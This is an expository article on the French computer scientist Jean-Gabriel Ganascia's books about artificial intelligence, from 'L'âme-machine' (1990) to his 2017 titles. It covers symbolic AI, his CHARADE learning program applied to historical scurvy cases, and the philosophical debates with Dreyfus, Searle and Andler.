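# Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's early books on artificial intelligence, from "L'âme-machine" (1990) to 2017

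## Ganascia and French AI in the 1980s

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (born 1955) is a French computer scientist who also trained in philosophy. He works on artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to reproduce on a computer what people do when they reason, recognise or learn. He has written about AI for general readers since 1990, starting with *L'âme-machine* ("The Machine Soul"). Two short books on common but unexamined beliefs about AI followed in 2007 and 2017. In a fourth, *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), he rejects the prediction that machines will one day surpass human intelligence, improve themselves and permanently change the human condition.

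When "L'âme-machine" came out in 1990, Ganascia had worked in symbolic AI for about ten years. This branch of AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and reasons by manipulating them. Building such programs had taught him how much their success depended on the people who prepared them.

### Training and career

Ganascia first studied mathematics and physics with engineering in mind, then took a physics degree at Orsay, south of Paris, and a postgraduate diploma in theoretical acoustics, according to the biography on Technology and Society. He studied philosophy at the same time. The profile *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*, from the research project How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?, dates both his bachelor's degree in philosophy at the Sorbonne and his master's in AI at the University of Paris VI to 1980. He received a master's in philosophy a year later.

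Ganascia then wrote two theses at Paris-Sud University in Orsay. According to Polytechnique Insights, in *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*, his 1983 doctorate was on knowledge-based systems and his 1987 *thèse d'État*, the higher French doctorate of the time, was on symbolic learning. Knowledge-based systems are programs that store knowledge about a field separately from the procedures used to reason with it.

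In 1988 Ganascia became a professor at Paris VI, where he taught computing, AI and cognitive science. He also took charge of the ACASA research team, which at first worked on symbolic learning and ways of acquiring knowledge for programs. From 1988 to 1992 he also held a post in the engineering department of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, whose ethics committee he would chair much later.

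Ganascia gave two reasons for choosing AI in a La Réserve Magazine interview, *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?* He had studied engineering and philosophy, and saw the analysis of thought by machine as "an excellent means of combining my two fields of interest". He had also done his military service in a unit that examined night surveillance images, work so laborious that he wondered whether a machine could do the recognition and spare people whole nights in front of a screen. He told this story some three decades later, while promoting his book on the Singularity, and may have made it neater than it was. The dates of his degrees support at least the first reason.

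### How an expert system works

The best-known product of symbolic AI in those years was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules gathered from human specialists to reach conclusions in a narrow field. MYCIN, an American program of the 1970s, did this for bacterial infections. An invented example on a smaller scale needs only two rules:

- Rule 1: IF a crew has had no fresh fruit or vegetables for three months, THEN the crew lacks vitamin C.
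- Rule 2: IF the crew lacks vitamin C AND a sailor's gums are bleeding, THEN the sailor probably has scurvy.

A user enters two facts: the ship has carried no fresh food for three months, and one sailor has bleeding gums. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, compares the facts with the conditions of each rule. At first only Rule 1 applies, because Rule 2 requires a fact about vitamin C. The engine adds Rule 1's conclusion to the list of facts and checks the rules again. Both conditions of Rule 2 now hold, so the program concludes that the sailor probably has scurvy. If the ship's doctor asks why, the program can display the two rules it used.

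Neither rule refers to the other, so a specialist can add a third or correct the first without rewriting the program. This was a large part of the appeal. But obtaining the rules is difficult. Someone has to question specialists, who often cannot say how they reach their judgements, and write out hundreds of rules that do not contradict one another. Ganascia's 1987 thesis, *AGAPE et CHARADE*, addressed this problem. It is named after two techniques of symbolic learning, which its subtitle says are for building knowledge bases. If a program could learn the rules from recorded cases, specialists would not have to dictate them.

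### Drawing a rule from examples

In machine learning, a program derives rules or other regularities from examples instead of being given them. Research began with perceptrons, the ancestors of today's neural networks, which learn by adjusting the numbers in a formula. Nicolas (1992) recounts in *Quelques travaux sur l'apprentissage automatique* that researchers turned in the 1970s to more complex models: decision trees, rules and logical formulas. Ganascia's work belongs to this second line of research, which produces rules that a person can read and dispute.

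In *CHARADE* (1987), a conference paper from the year of the thesis, Ganascia says the program needs a language for describing cases, axioms about what the language's terms mean, and a set of examples. The clearest demonstration of the program is *Discovery of the Causes of Scurvy* (1993), in which Corruble and Ganascia gave CHARADE 25 cases of scurvy and its remission, dating from 1602 to 1810, from a French medical encyclopaedia of 1880. They described each case by up to ten attributes, including temperature, humidity, hygiene, diet and the severity of the disease on a scale from 0 to 5. In five of the cases the sailors had no fresh fruit or vegetables.

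| Case | Date | Fresh fruit or vegetables | Severity of scurvy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1609 | none | 3 |
| 5 | 1602–1604 | none | 3 or more |
| 7 | 1720–1730 | none | 2 to 3 |
| 9 | 1740 | none | 3 or more |
| 11 | 1783 | none | 3 or more |

Every case without fresh food has a severity of at least 2, so CHARADE produced the rule "IF there are no fresh fruit or vegetables, THEN severity is at least 2."

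All five cases also happened at sea, but the program rejects the rule "IF at sea, THEN severity is at least 2" because it checks each candidate rule against the whole file, and case 1 is a counterexample. That case is a ship off India with a severity of 0. It had the same heat and damp air as case 2, but there was fresh food on board.

If *E(A)* is the set of cases that fit description *A*, the rule "if *A* then *B*" passes the test only if *E(A)* lies wholly inside *E(B)*. Adding a condition to *A* can only shrink *E(A)* or leave it unchanged, so the program starts from the most general descriptions and works towards more specific ones. Ganascia's theory treats the descriptions and the sets of cases as two linked algebraic structures (Boolean lattices), which makes this search systematic. IRMA, in its biography *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*, credits the thesis with pioneering the algebra behind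 association rules, a standard tool for finding regularities in databases. CHARADE also keeps looking for other rules that fit a case after one rule has classified it, which makes the search longer. ID3, a better-known program of the period, sets the case aside at that point.

Suppose we add an invented report of a crew ten days out of port, with no fresh food and nobody ill. The case fits the rule's condition but contradicts its conclusion. On its default setting, CHARADE then drops the rule, however many cases supported it. A "statistical" setting tolerates exceptions, but Corruble and Ganascia did not use it. Any rule reached by induction, whether from five cases or five thousand, may fail on the next one, whereas the expert system's conclusion about the sailor follows from its rules.

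The invented case creates another problem because it differs from the other five in how long the crew had gone without fresh food, which none of the ten attributes records. The program might still save its rule by adding a condition that happens to set the new case apart, such as cleaner quarters, but it cannot find the real reason without an attribute that describes it. Ganascia later made this a general hypothesis in *Reconstructing True Wrong Inductions* (2008), where he traces mistaken theories to missing facts, poor descriptions of known facts, and implicit knowledge that people pass on socially.

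The scurvy study bears on the last of these. Without any medical theory, CHARADE produced 12 rules, and the two about the presence or absence of fresh food covered 18 of the 25 cases, more than any other explanation. None of the 12 mentioned humidity. Yet James Lind, the naval physician famous for his 1753 treatise on scurvy, held damp air to be the main predisposing cause. Corruble and Ganascia suspected that a theory of the time lay behind this view. Physicians of Lind's day believed that damp air blocks the pores, so that corrupted fluids stay in the body and poison it, while the acid in fruit cleans them. The two researchers wrote this belief as a handful of axioms and ran the program again. This time the rules about the state of the fluids covered 23 cases, more than the correct explanation based on fresh food.

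The corrupted-fluids theory ranked first partly because of gaps in the record. Seven of the 25 cases lack information on fresh food, while the axioms allowed the program to infer corrupted fluids from a dirty ship alone. Corruble and Ganascia read the result as a sign of the theory's greater explanatory power, and so as a reason why physicians held on to it for so long. Because the study has only 25 cases, and axioms written to recover a known error, it illustrates how Lind's contemporaries may have reasoned but cannot establish that they reasoned this way. It does establish that CHARADE, with the same cases and the same method, ranked a different cause first once people had changed the background knowledge.

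### Hopes and disappointments

Ganascia joined an existing community of French AI researchers. Jacques Pitrat had begun a thesis on automatic theorem-proving in 1960 and went on to supervise 70 doctorates. *Introduction (FR)* (Baron and Grandbastien, 2022), the preface to a volume in Pitrat's memory, describes the group that grew up around him at Paris VI. Pitrat's colleague Jean-Louis Laurière led a team there called "Systèmes Experts" until 1988, when he left for a job in industry.

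Companies were also interested in AI. In the mid-1980s Jean-Luc Dormoy wrote a thesis at the state electricity company EDF, under Laurière's supervision, on using AI tools in the running of nuclear power stations. From 1989 to 1996 researchers at EDF, IBM and the carmaker Renault organised an AI seminar in the Paris region.

Pitrat wanted to go far beyond useful assistants and build general systems that would exceed human intelligence. He worked for his last 30 years on CAIA, an artificial AI researcher, which he regarded as one step on a very long road to the Singularity. He and Ganascia worked in the same Paris VI laboratory, LAFORIA. To Ganascia, the idea he would attack in 2017 was therefore not an import from California, since Pitrat, the founder of French AI research, held a version of it.

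The expert systems ran into trouble as they grew. A program with many rules also needs a way to choose which to try first and which to ignore. Baron and Grandbastien trace Pitrat's work on "metaknowledge", or knowledge about how to use knowledge, to this problem, which he was already tackling in the early 1980s. The rules also held only within their narrow field. Lucas de Souza's 1992 master's thesis from Québec, *Intelligence artificielle et philosophie*, has a section on the technical limits of such "top-down" AI and the return of its rival, connectionism, which builds on networks of simple units.

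In *Intelligence artificielle*, Vayre (2021) offers an explanation for the whole cycle from the 1950s to the early 1990s. He argues that AI was a science with real results but also, from the start, a business of promises, and that its early applications failed badly. His detailed cases are mostly American laboratories, so the argument applies to France only by analogy. It does fit a field in which the same rule-based methods attracted both a power company that ran reactors and a researcher who hoped to surpass the human mind.

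### Two philosophical objections

A French reader who took up the subject in 1990 would also have met the criticisms of two American philosophers, which Lucas de Souza sets side by side. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled understanding is not rule-following. An experienced driver sees what to do without reciting rules as a learner does. Someone must also judge whether a rule applies in a given situation. If a further rule settles that, someone must judge whether that one applies too, and the regress ends only in know-how that nobody has put into words. Lucas de Souza lists tolerance of ambiguity and the power to tell the essential from the inessential among the human abilities that Dreyfus contrasts with the machine. On this account, optimism about AI rests on unproved assumptions, chiefly that people can turn all they know into formal rules and that the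 world divides into separate facts to which the rules can apply. Learning programs answer some of this, since CHARADE found rules that no specialist had dictated. But Corruble and Ganascia had already picked ten attributes out of everything that happens on a ship, so they had still sorted the essential from the inessential themselves.

John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols is not the same as understanding what they mean. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rule book in his own language. He receives slips of paper with Chinese characters, looks up the shapes, copies out the characters that the book prescribes, and passes them back. People outside take the answers for those of a Chinese speaker, yet the man understands nothing, and a computer that runs a program does only what he does. Searle was objecting to strong AI, the thesis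 that a suitably programmed machine would really have a mind. He did not object to weak AI, which claims only useful simulation. Strong AI draws on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, so that in principle a machine could have one. Functionalists reply that the man is only a part, and that the whole room, including the book and slips, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book, do all the work in his head, and still not know a word of Chinese. The two sides disagree about whether his head could then contain a second understanding that he himself has no access to.

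Ganascia told La Réserve Magazine that AI is a scientific discipline that tries to simulate human intelligence with machines, and that the machines owe their intelligence to the people who made them. Searle could have accepted this definition. Dreyfus's objection is harder to avoid, because it is about what programs will manage to do, and a simulation can fail at that too.

### The books

- 1990: *L'âme-machine*, Seuil.
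- 2007: *L'intelligence artificielle*, Le Cavalier Bleu, 127 pages. This is the title in library catalogues. "Idées reçues" ("received ideas") is the name of the series, in which the book is number 138.
- 2017: *Intelligence artificielle : vers une domination programmée ?* ("Artificial intelligence: towards a programmed domination?"), Le Cavalier Bleu.
- 2017: *Le mythe de la Singularité*, Seuil.

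## "L'âme-machine", 1990

Seuil published *L'âme-machine* (1990), a 279-page book subtitled "the stakes of artificial intelligence", in its "Science ouverte" series. French readers could already read AI's best-known critics in French. A translation of Dreyfus's book had appeared in 1984, and the first issue of the French journal Quaderni, *Genèse de l'intelligence artificielle* (1987), included Searle's essay on the Chinese room. "Science ouverte" had also published Jacques Arsac's *Les machines à penser* ("Thinking Machines") in 1987. Farine (1992), in a survey of the debate for a Canadian education journal, reports that Arsac rejected phrases such as "thinking machines" and "intelligent systems" as abuses of language.

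The evidence for how Ganascia argued comes mainly from Lucas de Souza, who quotes two passages of the book in his 1992 thesis and refers to two more. The passages are near the beginning (pages 23 and 26–32) and in a discussion of philosophy towards the end (pages 220–223). They show how Ganascia understood the aim of AI and answered its critics, but not what he may have written about jobs, industry or politics.

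### Soul and machine

The title recalls *L'homme-machine* ("Man a Machine"), a work of the 1740s by the French physician and philosopher Julien de La Mettrie. Lucas de Souza traces the dispute behind it to Descartes, who held that the human body is a machine made by God but the soul is not. Descartes wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but could never arrange words to answer whatever anyone said in its presence. La Mettrie saw no need for a separate soul. He described the human body as an immense clock, in which the seconds wheel can stop while the minutes wheel keeps turning.

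Ganascia's title replaces "man" in La Mettrie's "L'homme-machine" with "soul". Taken literally, it would mean that the soul is also a machine, a claim close to strong AI. Ganascia is more cautious in the book itself.

A few pages in, Ganascia discusses the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine succeeds if the judge cannot tell which is which. Descartes had used nearly the same criterion, conversation on any subject, but Turing expected machines to meet it. Lucas de Souza cites Ganascia's discussion of Turing when describing the view that a machine would be intelligent if it could imitate what people do. On that view, researchers can study what a mind does without having to define it.

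### Functions without a copy of the brain

Early researchers often compared the computer with the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the nerve cell as a logical switch, and Turing also used the comparison. Ganascia comments on page 23 that interest had shifted from imitating the moving body to the brain alone. But people knew so little about the brain that any simulation of it was "an extremely crude model". He concludes that the comparison has only a practical use. Researchers need not reproduce the physiology faithfully, but can use the image of the brain to pick out the main functions and then simulate those.

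A program from Lucas de Souza's survey of early AI makes the steps easy to follow, though the example is not Ganascia's. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT (1965) solved simple algebra problems written in English. Take an invented one: "The number of sailors equals 3 times the number of officers. The number of officers equals 12. What is the number of sailors?" STUDENT split sentences at words such as "times" and "equals" and treated the phrases in between as variables. With *s* for the sailors and *o* for the officers, this gives:

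*s* = 3 × *o*

*o* = 12

So *s* is 36. A person might set up the same equations and get the same answer. But if we replace "sailors" with a made-up word such as "florps", the program works as before, because it uses the word only as a label. Bobrow was open about this, explaining that when he wrote "the computer understands English", he meant only the restricted English that his program accepted.

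Bobrow took a task that people need intelligence to do, worked out which operations lead to the result, and made a machine carry them out. He did not have to give the machine a mind or artificial neurons. STUDENT simulates intelligence by performing the operations and reaching the answer. To possess intelligence as AI's critics understood it, the program would also have to grasp that the answer is about people on a ship. The aim, as Ganascia describes it on page 23, requires only the simulation.

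It also requires someone to decide which functions are the main ones. Bobrow chose equality and five arithmetical operations. If a user enters 2.5 officers, the equations allow an answer of 7.5 sailors, which a child would know is impossible. A simulation can therefore perform every function its makers chose and still lack one they took for granted.

### Whose knowledge is it?

In 1991 Ganascia wrote a research report for his laboratory, *L'hypothèse du "Knowledge Level"*, on an idea of the American AI pioneer Allen Newell. Newell had proposed in 1982 that we can describe a program at a level above its symbols, as an agent that has goals and knowledge and chooses the actions it knows will serve its goals. Chess players do this when they say that the computer "knows its queen is in danger". It is hard to decide whether such a remark describes something in the machine or is merely a convenient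 way to talk about it.

In *Nature, Culture et Artefacture*, Bachimont (1993) takes from this report the definition of knowledge as what links a subject to an object, a definition Ganascia had presented as common and convenient. On this definition, a rule in a computer file is knowledge only if there is a subject for whom it is about something, which could be either the program or the person who uses it.

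Bachimont, who worked at the French medical research institute INSERM, chose the user. He starts from two kinds of medical knowledge. Doctors can measure the balance of salts in the body and describe it with equations that experiments have tested. A program that calculates with those equations inherits their validity. Doctors express the link between a patient's symptoms and a diagnosis in ordinary language, however, and have to interpret what they see. A program can store their words and the rules that connect them, but it processes the words only as shapes.

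Newell replied that inside a program, the expression "1 + 2" stands for 3, because any function applied to it behaves as if it had received 3. The expression thus has a meaning for the program itself, without a human having to supply it. Bachimont grants that the expression has a role in the calculation, but denies that this role amounts to what a doctor understands by a symptom.

He concludes that a program has knowledge exactly to the extent that its user interprets its operations as reasoning with knowledge. Users should evaluate a program by checking whether its behaviour reflects the knowledge they would apply to the same problem. Whether the machine is clever or stupid does not matter. Bachimont sees it more as a machine that gives people something to think about than as "a machine that thinks".

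This conclusion is Bachimont's own. Ganascia's definition allows it but does not require it, since a follower of Newell could reply that the program is the subject. In his own research, Ganascia studied an earlier stage, at which people supply the knowledge, as they did with CHARADE's case descriptions and axioms. In the two men's work taken together, people decide what the symbols stand for before the program runs and make sense of the result afterwards.

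### If a machine did everything a mind does

Suppose engineers reproduced all the functions of a mind instead of a few main ones. Their machine would notice that half a sailor is absurd, ask where the ship was going and worry about the crew. A functionalist would say the machine has a mind, and it is hard to identify anything it lacks.

Searle answered that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a machine that simulates addition really adds, so the dispute depends on whether thinking is more like rain or more like addition. STUDENT's 36 is a correct answer, not an imitation of one, but it does not follow that anything in the machine knows how many sailors there are.

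On page 220, Ganascia wrote that the distinction between weak and strong AI only marked off the part of AI that had provided "pretext and argument" for a different philosophical attitude, functionalism. If so, a philosopher who refutes functionalism refutes a doctrine that borrowed from AI, and AI researchers can continue their work. This partly fits Searle's argument, because he accepted weak AI. But a little earlier, Ganascia described Searle as trying to prove that AI would never "simulate the mind on a machine", which is imprecise because Searle accepted simulation.

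Lucas de Souza cites the next three pages when he notes that some authors find the weak–strong distinction problematic. He agrees with them, but for his own reason. He argues that existing programs perform tasks that require intelligence only in a weak sense, such as logic and learning by rules. Researchers may hope to build something stronger one day, but their present work does not rely on a strong notion of intelligence. On this view, strong AI is a hope or a philosophical thesis rather than a kind of research, and Searle's attack hardly applies to laboratory work.

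This defends AI against Searle's objection but doesn't answer the functionalist. Like the functionalist, Ganascia starts by separating what the brain does from the organ that does it. His best reply could draw on the 1991 definition and say that the machine lacks a subject for whom the symbols are about something. A functionalist will say that being a subject is another function, which a machine with senses, a memory and some representation of itself might perform. To reject this, Ganascia would need a further premise, such as Searle's claim that only something with the causal powers of a brain can have a mind. He gives none in the passages that Lucas de Souza and Bachimont report. His position works as an account of what AI researchers need to assume, but it leaves open whether a complete simulation would have a mind.

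### Debates with Daniel Andler

Daniel Andler, a French mathematician who became a philosopher of cognitive science, came to AI as a critic. In an interview with Florian Forestier for the *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*, he recalls meeting Dreyfus at Berkeley in 1970, while he was working on a mathematics thesis. Dreyfus's seminar taught him that showing a machine cannot think was much harder than he had imagined. He later helped with the French translation of Dreyfus's book. In 1984 he criticised the symbolic research programme at a conference in honour of Herbert Simon, one of its founders. Over the next few years he debated French specialists, including Pitrat and Ganascia.

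Andler does not tell Forestier what Ganascia answered, so we have to compare what each man wrote about the standing of AI. In his preface to the 1984 translation, which Lucas de Souza quotes, Andler wrote that AI was not a science, or not yet, nor even a discipline, but at most a "speciality". He granted that philosophers could use it to try out ideas, but suspected that the best recent work on the border between the two fields owed more to its authors' philosophical insight than to AI. Ganascia, by contrast, wrote on page 220 that functionalist philosophers use AI for their own purposes and that AI can do without them.

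They also drew different conclusions from the human work that goes into a program. Andler now bases his argument on a distinction between a problem and a situation, which he develops in his recent book *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*. He may have argued differently in the 1980s. He says AI researchers ask for the relevant features of a situation and then model how to act on them. But people use their intelligence to find those features, so the researchers are asking for the result of the intelligence they want to reproduce. In the sailors problem, someone has already decided that the numbers matter and the weather does not.

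Ganascia could have accepted this as a description of his own programs. But he treated the preparation as a research problem, and had devoted his 1987 thesis to automating part of it. Andler considers it a category mistake to think that an AI system could acquire a sense of situations.

Recent language models count against a simple version of Andler's argument. As he explains in the same interview, they learn by predicting hidden words in unlabelled text, so no one has to list the relevant features for them. Andler could reply that the people who wrote the text had already judged what was worth mentioning. But the human contribution would then be less direct, and he would be conceding that a machine can pick up a good deal of relevance without anyone spelling it out.

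Neural networks interested Andler in the 1980s mainly because they offered an alternative to the symbolic tradition. At a round table he organised in 1985, Yann LeCun met Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he went on to develop the training of networks with many layers. Such networks now dominate AI, but their success is compatible with Ganascia's remark on page 23 about crude models of the brain. Andler attributes that success to mathematical advances, the graphics cards made for video games, and a striking victory in an image-recognition contest in 2012, and does not mention a more faithful copy of the brain.

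### A defence of AI more than a warning

Judging from these passages, *L'âme-machine* was chiefly a defence of AI as a field of research. The opponents Ganascia names on page 220 are philosophers who thought AI could not keep its promises. He played down the idea that AI was on the way to copying the brain, but he did so to make the field's aims look reasonable. None of the passages concerns machines that overtake or threaten humanity.

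Ganascia also had less of that kind of prophecy to oppose in 1990. Andler and Khamassi (2026) describe how AI researchers gave up the ambition of building an artificial general intelligence for a long time, until progress in generative AI revived it. Ganascia's colleague Pitrat was an exception. A blurb for Ganascia's *Le mythe de la Singularité* calls *L'âme-machine* "précurseur", a forerunner, but that label is promotional and dates from 27 years later.

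Two works from Québec in the spring of 1992 give an idea of the book's early reception. In one, Farine divides the debate into supporters and opponents. The supporters include the American AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who expected parallel computers to help machines eventually understand words. Farine sides with the British physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that a machine without consciousness cannot reach human thought. Farine's seven references include Arsac's book but not Ganascia's, and he says little about the view that AI can succeed at simulation while the question of mind stays open.

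Lucas de Souza made more use of *L'âme-machine*. He included Ganascia's comparison of Dreyfus and Searle in his introduction and, like Ganascia, he concluded that Searle's real target is functionalism.

### The short introduction of 1993

Ganascia published another book for general readers in 1993, *L'Intelligence artificielle*, number 4 in Flammarion's pocket series "Dominos". It is a different work from his 2007 book of the same title. It has 126 pages, including some photographs, and is less than half as long as *L'âme-machine*. Its title no longer includes the soul or the "stakes". The library record has no list of chapters, so it is unclear whether Ganascia also dropped the discussion of Dreyfus, Searle and functionalism.

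## The books on received ideas, 2007 and 2017

By the time Ganascia wrote his next introduction to AI, in 2007, he was also thinking about the effects of computers on society. In 2005 he gave a lecture on ethics and information technology for the Mouvement Universel de la Responsabilité Scientifique, a French association concerned with the responsibility of scientists. He borrowed his approach from the anthropologist Georges Balandier, who thought technology was creating new territories for anthropologists just as they were running out of unknown peoples to describe. Ganascia proposed to visit the world of information as a foreign explorer would, and drew a rough map of it with seven regions: privacy, business, politics, crime, the integrity of the individual, technological risk and the foundations of ethics.

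### The worries of 2005

Few of these dangers require an intelligent machine. Anyone who combined the records of bank cards, health cards and mobile phones could follow a person everywhere, and Ganascia expected the technical and legal obstacles to be temporary. With electronic voting, officials could show voters that the system had recorded their choice correctly only by sending the ballot back, and the vote would then no longer be secret.

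More than half of all e-mail was already spam. Ganascia thought the only effective remedy was an electronic stamp, a small charge on each message. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent, someone who sends 20 messages a day would pay two cents, while an advertiser who sends ten million would pay 10,000 euros.

Ganascia also worried about memory. Engineers would soon be able to record everything a child sees and hears throughout life, but he held that people need to forget in order to develop. With constant assistance, they might also grow too lazy to learn anything. Archives were also becoming more fragile, since a CD-ROM becomes unreadable within 50 years.

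On technological risk, Ganascia distinguished real failures from imaginary ones. He cited the "year 2000 bug", a fault in how older programs stored dates, as a technical problem that the public had treated as an apocalypse. The example is weaker than it looks, because programmers had spent years correcting the fault before 2000.

He then turned to two predictions of catastrophe. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that hordes of intelligent artificial beings would destroy humanity, and Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun, had warned that nanotechnologies would spread and cause an ecological disaster. Ganascia replied that such predictions had "absolutely no rational foundation" and that both men were seeking sensation. He attacked their motives but gave no argument against their predictions, though he did tell his audience that he was crossing seven regions "at a run".

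He thought the greater risks came from social, political and economic change, and from people's ignorance of the new world they were entering. He was especially concerned that they would confuse the real with the imaginary. A book that examines popular beliefs about AI one at a time suits that concern.

### The format and the editions

Le Cavalier Bleu, a Paris publisher, started the series "Idées reçues" in 2001. The name recalls Flaubert's satirical dictionary of clichés. Each chapter examines one widespread belief. The volumes are 18 or 19 cm high, according to the library record of Le Cavalier Bleu's *Idées reçues* (2001), and are numbered up to 224.

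The format makes an author address what readers already think, but a one-sentence belief often contains several claims. "AI copies the brain" may refer to how programs work or to what researchers hope to build, and an author can refute one of these claims without refuting the other.

It is unclear whether the 2017 book is a revised edition of the 2007 one. They have the same author, publisher and subject but different titles, and neither the library record of the first nor a bookseller's record of the second mentions a revision. The 2017 book is not a plain reprint, because the two differ in size.

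| Publication | Pages | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 127 | 18 cm |
| April 2017 | 216 | 20.5 cm |
| January 2022 (paperback of the 2017 book) | 200 | 18 cm |

The books in the first and last rows are the most useful to compare because their pages are equally tall. The later book has over 50% more pages. Unless the printer used much larger type, Ganascia either added a good deal to the old text or wrote a new one.

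The publisher names three beliefs in its summary of Ganascia's 2017 book:

- AI reproduces the activity of our brain.
- AI ensures that computers never make mistakes.
- We will eventually become the slaves of computers.

The summary also raises the question of whether machines now have a mind, or even consciousness. Catalogue records give no chapter titles for the 2007 book, so it is unclear which of these beliefs Ganascia had already discussed in it. He gives his reasons for rejecting them, except for the belief about slavery, in the 2005 lecture and in interviews from 2014 and from after the Singularity book was published. He may argue differently in the chapters themselves.

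### What happened between the two books

The 2017 summary begins with recent successes. A machine had beaten the world champion at the board game Go, some programs were building knowledge automatically from "Big Data", and others recognised speech and understood texts in ordinary language. The Go victory, at least, cannot have been in the 2007 book, because Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

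CNRS Le Journal's *Des machines enfin intelligentes ?*, an article for general readers, traces the methods behind these successes to networks with many layers, which researchers already knew how to train in the 1980s. In 1989 Yann LeCun used one to read handwritten postcodes. But the method needed more computing power and more examples than researchers then had. Jérôme Lang, a research director at the CNRS, recalls in the article how hard it was to assemble a few hundred photographs labelled by students. Researchers could later draw on hundreds of millions that internet users had labelled while solving Captchas, the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human.

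This change worked against symbolic AI, in which Ganascia had trained. Symbolic programs cope badly with errors in their data, whereas networks perform better with more examples. But a trained network, unlike CHARADE, gives users no indication of the reasoning behind its answer.

The publisher kept the 2017 summary for the January 2022 paperback, according to the bookseller's record. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months later, so even the latest edition is older than the chatbots through which many people now know AI.

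### Does AI reproduce the activity of the brain?

Ganascia answered this belief partly with history. He told Gras (2014), in *De l'intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques*, that the researchers who named the field in 1955 wanted to study intelligence by artificial means, not to reproduce it. They thought they could divide intelligence into aspects and have a machine reproduce each one separately. The public soon took this as a plan to rebuild intelligence itself.

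Milad Doueihi, a historian of religions who took part in the same interview, added a reason from the mathematician John von Neumann. A "short code" allows one computer to imitate the behaviour of another. Von Neumann suspected that computing imitates the brain in a similar way, giving the same results without giving access to the brain's own language. For example, a person may work out 12 × 15 by adding 150 and 30, while a calculator uses binary digits. Both get 180, and the answer doesn't show which method produced it.

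Neural networks are only loosely modelled on the brain. Their designers borrowed the idea of layers from the visual cortex, according to CNRS Le Journal, but not much more. An artificial neuron is a mathematical function that turns several numbers into one.

Suppose that a very simple one receives the numbers 1 and 2 and multiplies them by "weights" of 0.5 and −0.1. It adds the results and gives 0.3. If the correct answer is 1, the error is 0.7. A training program then changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the number that came in. With a step size of 0.1, the calculation is:

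0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.57

−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.04

The neuron now gives 0.57 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.65, which is closer to 1. In a network with many layers, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Developers still train today's language models, which have billions of weights, by adjusting numbers in this way. This does not require a faithful model of a living cell, so Ganascia's correction is still accurate as a description of how the programs work.

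He was equally cautious about describing the brain as a computer. When La Réserve Magazine asked him about Elon Musk's project for brain implants to extend memory, he answered that memory is more than stored information. He said it is spread through the brain and takes conscious, subconscious and associative forms. He added that whoever controlled such a device could insert or erase whatever they liked, which would be reason enough to avoid it.

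His account of the field's aims has held up less well. Andler and Khamassi describe a revival of the ambition to build a general intelligence, which implies that researchers had held it before. Pitrat certainly did. The 1955 plan also leads in that direction, since anyone who can reproduce every aspect of intelligence separately will be tempted to combine them. Ganascia's account fits the decades when researchers built one program for chess and another for diagnosis, but not a period when the same language model translates, writes software and solves equations, and its makers hope for more.

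### Do computers never make mistakes?

In the 2005 lecture, Ganascia warned that an error in an aircraft's control software could be catastrophic, and reminded his audience of the European rocket Ariane 5. On the rocket's first flight, in June 1996, a number in the guidance software exceeded 32,767, the largest value that could be stored in the space allotted to it. The guidance system shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced such a large value.

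The computer on Ariane 5 followed its instructions exactly, but they were wrong for the new rocket, and wrong instructions produce a wrong result even when a machine carries them out perfectly. People who think that computers never make mistakes are often thinking of how reliably computers follow instructions, and they are nearly right about that.

Programs that learn from examples can fail even when their code contains no mistakes. Ganascia told La Réserve Magazine that a machine could recognise millions of faces with 99% precision, far better than any person. If this means one error in 100 faces, a camera system that checks a million people will get 10,000 wrong. He added that police use of such systems needs ethical scrutiny, though he cited the risk of a nightmarish society rather than the errors.

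Language models often give a confident answer when they lack the correct one, a kind of mistake that few readers in 2007 would have expected from a computer. A simple scoring rule can reward this habit. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model lacks the answers to 40 of the questions but has a one in four chance of guessing each correctly. Guessing every time would earn it about 10 points and produce about 30 false answers, while leaving all 40 blank would earn it nothing.

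Developers can change the rule to deduct a point for each false answer. The model would then lose about 20 points overall by making the same guesses, so it would do better to decline. It could still make mistakes, because it can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

A model may also answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, because many models pick each next piece of text at random from among the most probable ones. If a model is right 97% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of ten right answers in a row is about 74%.

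This correction has held up best of Ganascia's. The belief is most nearly true in formal proof, where a checking program accepts an argument only if every step follows from fixed rules, but even there someone can state the wrong theorem and get a valid proof of it.

### Do machines have a mind?

The publisher groups together the questions of whether machines have become intelligent, have a mind or are conscious, but Ganascia kept them apart. He told Gras that AI is limited to building machines with certain abilities, while cognitive science uses artificial means to study cognition and extends to questions such as consciousness. This is hard to reconcile with his statement a few minutes earlier that the purpose of AI itself was to study intelligence. On either definition, though, an AI researcher can succeed without making anything conscious.

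He also pointed out the irony that AI researchers make considerable use of work by Searle, whose Chinese room is the best-known argument against machine minds. They use his theory of speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as promising or giving orders. If one program sends another a message that it will deliver a file by noon, for example, the designers can treat the message as a promise, record an obligation and have the second program send an alert if the file is late. The designers can use Searle's theory to organise the programs' behaviour in this way without either program understanding what a promise is.

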